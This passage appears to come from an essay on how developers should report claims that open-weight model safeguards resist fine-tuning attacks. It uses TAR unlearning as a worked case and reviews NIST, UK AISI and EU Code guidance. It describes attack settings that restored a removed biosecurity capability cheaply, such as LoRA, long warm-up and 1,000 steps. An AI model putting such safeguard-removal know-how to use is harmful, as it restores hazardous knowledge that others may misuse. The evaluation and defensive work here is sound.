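The list of untested attacks should name attacks that a real attacker would think of, such as pruning, a longer run or a different prompt format. The list should never be empty, because no test covers every attack.

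Much of the form comes from published advice. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, justify any bound on the attacker, and report all the settings of each attack. They also recommend plotting attack success against the number of steps and running the attack on an undefended model. Qi and colleagues ask developers to name the modifications a safeguard is designed for and tested against, and their own re-tests give the best reason to report several seeds. The capability constraint and the reporting of the worst case beside the mean follow Hossain and colleagues, whose TamperBench software also makes every attack parameter explicit.

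The rest of the specification is inference from the cases described earlier: the cost units, the attacker's data, the edges of the ranges, the stopping rule for the search and the full list of successful configurations. Unlearning researchers already use reference models, but making them a standard part of a robustness report is also an inference.

Carlini and colleagues add that developers should release their code and the exact model they tested, with a one-line script that runs the whole defence on a given input. Outsiders need that model to check the result, which they could not do for adversarial logit pairing.

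### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance mostly covers the attackers' people and resources and has little on attack settings. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency, recommends comparing a red team (people who attack a system to test it) with a real attacker in expertise, resources and time. If the red team has less of any of these, the developer can compensate by giving it more access to the model or by splitting the task into easier parts. The guidelines also recommend that the red team know at least as much about the model as an attacker would.

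For each exercise, the developer records the red team's goal, expertise, resources, access and time. These entries would fill several fields of the form. However, NIST asks developers to document capability tests in enough detail for others to reproduce them, but asks only for a high-level summary of the results when red teams attack safeguards. A developer could follow the guidelines on red-teaming without recording the learning rates used in its attacks. The guidelines are a second public draft, and the consultation on them closed in March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*.

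The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a process with five steps:

- state what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they should stop and what the developer assumes
- list the planned safeguards
- gather evidence that they work, with help from third parties
- plan regular reassessments
- decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient

Regular reassessment suits a model that the developer runs on its own servers, because the developer can improve safeguards that new attacks have weakened. It is less useful for open weights, because the developer can't repair downloaded copies, so more of the testing has to happen before release.

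The form asks for limits in money or working time because such evidence can be used to estimate harm. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer that has a red team estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then enters that estimate into a numerical model of how much the AI would help people cause harm. A figure of 5,000 steps would have to be converted into money or working time before the developer could use it in the model.

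The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Its safety chapter is for developers of models that could pose large-scale risks. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers can follow the Code or show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

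Developers who sign the Code (English text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) commit to testing their safeguards under attacks such as fine-tuning. Their evaluators must be able to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it. They also need enough compute for long runs and repeats, and enough time, with 20 business days given as a suitable minimum for most tests. In a report to the EU's AI Office, the developer describes how it ran the tests, what access and resources the evaluators had, and the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold.

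Most of this information may never reach the public. The Code requires developers to publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal trade secrets.

The Code specifies a budget for one kind of attacker, a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. But this definition is for protecting the weights from theft, and the duty to protect them ends when the developer publishes them. For fine-tuning attacks, the developer has to work out the budget from its own account of who might misuse the model. An attacker with €1 million for fine-tuning could pay for hundreds of thousands of runs like those against TAR.

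Newer documents do not fill the gap. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft released on 9 November, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things, which could give evaluators a shared vocabulary for the form. The draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document on evaluations in July but left out red-team tests of safeguards, including automated tests of refusals.

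### Filling in the form for "resists 5,000 steps of fine-tuning"

TAR's developers originally claimed that it resisted fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests against 28 attacks. The claim alone specifies only the attacker's tool, fine-tuning, and the number of steps, but the published tests give much more detail. In the table, "blank" marks an entry that neither the claim nor the tests described earlier provide.

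| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Access and tools | Full access to the weights. Fine-tuning, including LoRA, but no other changes to the weights. |
| Hard limits | 5,000 steps, or about $9 of GPU time with batches of 64. Blank: the reason for 5,000. |
| Attacker's data | The biology forget set, the retain set or both. |
| Settings searched | A fixed list of 28 attacks. The later version of the paper has 26, with three seeds each, learning rates up to 4 × 10⁻⁵ and at most 30 steps of warm-up. |
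| Best value at an edge | Blank. Outside testers made the attack more reliable with 100 steps of warm-up and a decaying rate. |
| Stopping rule | A fixed number of steps. At least four of the 28 attacks ended after 1,000 steps, and all of the later 26 after 500. Blank: how many ran for 5,000. |
| Success measure and capability constraint | Score on WMDP's biosecurity questions. Blank: how much general ability the attacked model must keep. |
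| Controls | The undefended model scores 70.5%. Blank: a reference model. |
| Worst case, spread and mean | A mean of 35.2% over the later 26 attacks. In outside tests, above 60% in the best of five runs of 1,000 steps. Blank: the worst case at 5,000 steps. |
| Recovery curve | Curves of the attacker's loss. Blank: the biosecurity score at each stage. |
| Who attacked | The developers, who knew the defence fully, and later outside researchers with the released weights and code. |
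| Configurations that succeeded | LoRA for 1,000 steps, in the developers' own tests. In the outside tests, all six configurations in at least one run. |
| Not tested | Pruning and other ways to change the weights. In the developers' later tests, warm-up longer than 30 steps. |

The missing reference model matters little here, because the claim is about resistance, not about whether the knowledge is gone. The missing count of attacks that ran for the full 5,000 steps matters much more. If only one attack ran that long, the claim rests on a single configuration, however many shorter attacks the developers ran.

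The model's version also matters. The claim of 5,000 steps comes from an early version of the paper, the mean of 35.2% comes from a later version, and the outside testers attacked the second released model, so the three may not all concern the same weights.

Attacks of 1,000 steps broke the safeguard, so adding qualifications to "5,000 steps" would not make the original claim accurate. The developers had reported that their own LoRA attack succeeded, but the claim did not mention it. A form with a field for successful configurations would have put that result next to the claim.

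The word "resists" has to go too. Readers will take it as a statement about the worst case, whereas the main result is an average over a fixed list of attacks. What remains is a description of the tests:

> TAR's developers ran 26 fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each, with learning rates up to 4 × 10⁻⁵ and at most 30 steps of warm-up. The average biosecurity score after these attacks was 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model.

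This is about as strong as a single positive sentence can be on this evidence. It needs another beside it, since people who quote the result will otherwise leave out the failures:

Outside testers restored most of a released version's score with 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, at about $2 per run.

The developers could make a stronger claim about 500 steps if they searched properly for the best attack. They could try 40 random configurations, including LoRA and long warm-ups, then repeat the five most effective with five new seeds each. This would cost about $60 in GPU time at the price assumed earlier. If every attack failed, they could report a worst case instead of an average.

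Even then, the claim would cover only an attacker who spends about a dollar on the final run. This is easy to miss when the limit is given in steps, because 500 steps sounds like a lot of work. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to what they have tested, and point out that a defence can be progress without being completely robust. Converting the limit to money shows how much progress a narrow claim represents.

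### A short version for a small budget

An academic group with a hundred dollars for GPU time can't fill in every field, but it can still describe its test honestly in six lines:

- the exact model, with its weights and the attack code
- the methods and data that the attacker used
- the ranges, the number of configurations and the number of seeds
- the result of the same attack on the undefended model
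- the highest score among attacked copies that still work, with its configuration, and the mean
- the attacks that the group left out

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the group could try 20 random configurations once each, then repeat the best two with five new seeds each. These 30 runs would cost about $90. If all 20 configurations failed, the group could be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the configurations in its ranges succeed. If another group tried 20 more random configurations from the same ranges and those also failed, this upper limit would drop to about 7%.

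Because the short version has no reference model, it can support a claim that the listed attacks did not bring the knowledge back, but not a claim that the unlearning method removed it.

### Wording for three kinds of claim

The numbers in the sentences below are invented. A broad claim covers every change to the weights that an attacker of a certain size could afford:

> Outside testers spent $20,000 of GPU time attacking the defended model with 400 configurations of full fine-tuning, LoRA and pruning. Every attacked copy that kept 90% of its general ability scored 33% or lower on the hazardous-knowledge test, compared with 71% for the undefended model.

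Even this sentence reports only what the testers found, and it would be wrong to write that no attacker with $20,000 can do better.

A limited claim covers a weaker threat model. Qi and colleagues argue that safeguards of this kind can still be useful, for instance if they survive fine-tuning by people who have no wish to remove them:

> After LoRA fine-tuning at default settings on each of ten common harmless datasets, the model still refused at least 94% of harmful requests, compared with 96% before. The developers did not test deliberate attacks.

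The last sentence has to stay with the claim, or someone will quote the 94% as evidence of security.

With a comparative claim, the evaluator has to give each defence its own search:

> With 60 trials against each method over the same ranges, the strongest attack restored 35% of the removed knowledge under method A and 70% under method B. Method A also did better when the attacker had only the retain set.

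The evaluator tested with a second dataset because changing the data reversed the ranking of unlearning methods in Chen and colleagues' experiments. If the ranking had changed here, the evaluator should have reported both results and named no winner.

### Objections to standard reporting

Publishing the configurations that succeeded could help attackers. In the earlier cost example, copying a winning configuration saved the attacker nearly all of the $660 that a search would have cost. But $660 would not have stopped many of the people able to carry out the attack, and the settings are often routine ones that an attacker might well try anyway, such as a long warm-up.

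According to Carlini and colleagues, a defender can reasonably keep something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. A learning rate that breaks an open-weight model meets neither condition, because the developer can't change the copies that people already have, and anyone with the weights can find the rate with a sweep.

The argument for secrecy is much stronger for training data and specialist methods. A carefully built biology dataset could save an attacker months of expert work, and Wallace and colleagues had good reason to describe their training of gpt-oss only in outline. NIST recommends sharing as much detail as possible without creating risks to public safety. An evaluator can usually do this by publishing the ranges, the number of trials and the share that succeeded, while giving dangerous data only to the developer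 and vetted testers. For open-weight models, the developer should get the results before release, when it can still fix the safeguard or withhold the model.

Another objection is that long forms encourage box-ticking. Carlini and colleagues worried about this with their own checklist and made its first item a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. They expected some completely ineffective defences to satisfy every item, and noted that some of the strongest defences, such as the one by Mądry and colleagues, did not.

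Empty answers are easier to notice when a form asks for ranges and numbers instead of ticks, but readers still can't tell from the form whether the attack was faulty. The researchers who first re-tested *Ensemble everything everywhere* could have filled in every field in good faith, including a limit of 8/255 that their code failed to enforce. Researchers therefore still need to release the code and weights, and reviewers with time for only one check should run the attack.

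The last objection is that a fixed standard becomes a target, as a standard sweep can. The form reduces this problem because it standardises the report but not the choice of attacks.

Developers could still make a weak test look thorough. They could fill the list with nearly identical attacks, extend a range into values where no attack works, or set the capability constraint so strictly that the strongest attacks don't count. Readers can catch some of this by counting kinds of attack rather than individual attacks, and by asking for the worst case at several capability thresholds. An extended range is harder to spot unless the evaluator publishes the result of every trial. Attacks by outsiders are better protection than any reporting rule.

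The form will also need revision. Carlini and colleagues published their checklist as a living document because they expected the common errors to change after 2019. Under the EU Code, developers update their reports when new developments seriously undermine earlier evaluations. The same rule makes sense for robustness claims. When a new attack breaks a similar defence, the developer should run it against their own defence and update the form. Until then, readers should treat the old result as out of date.
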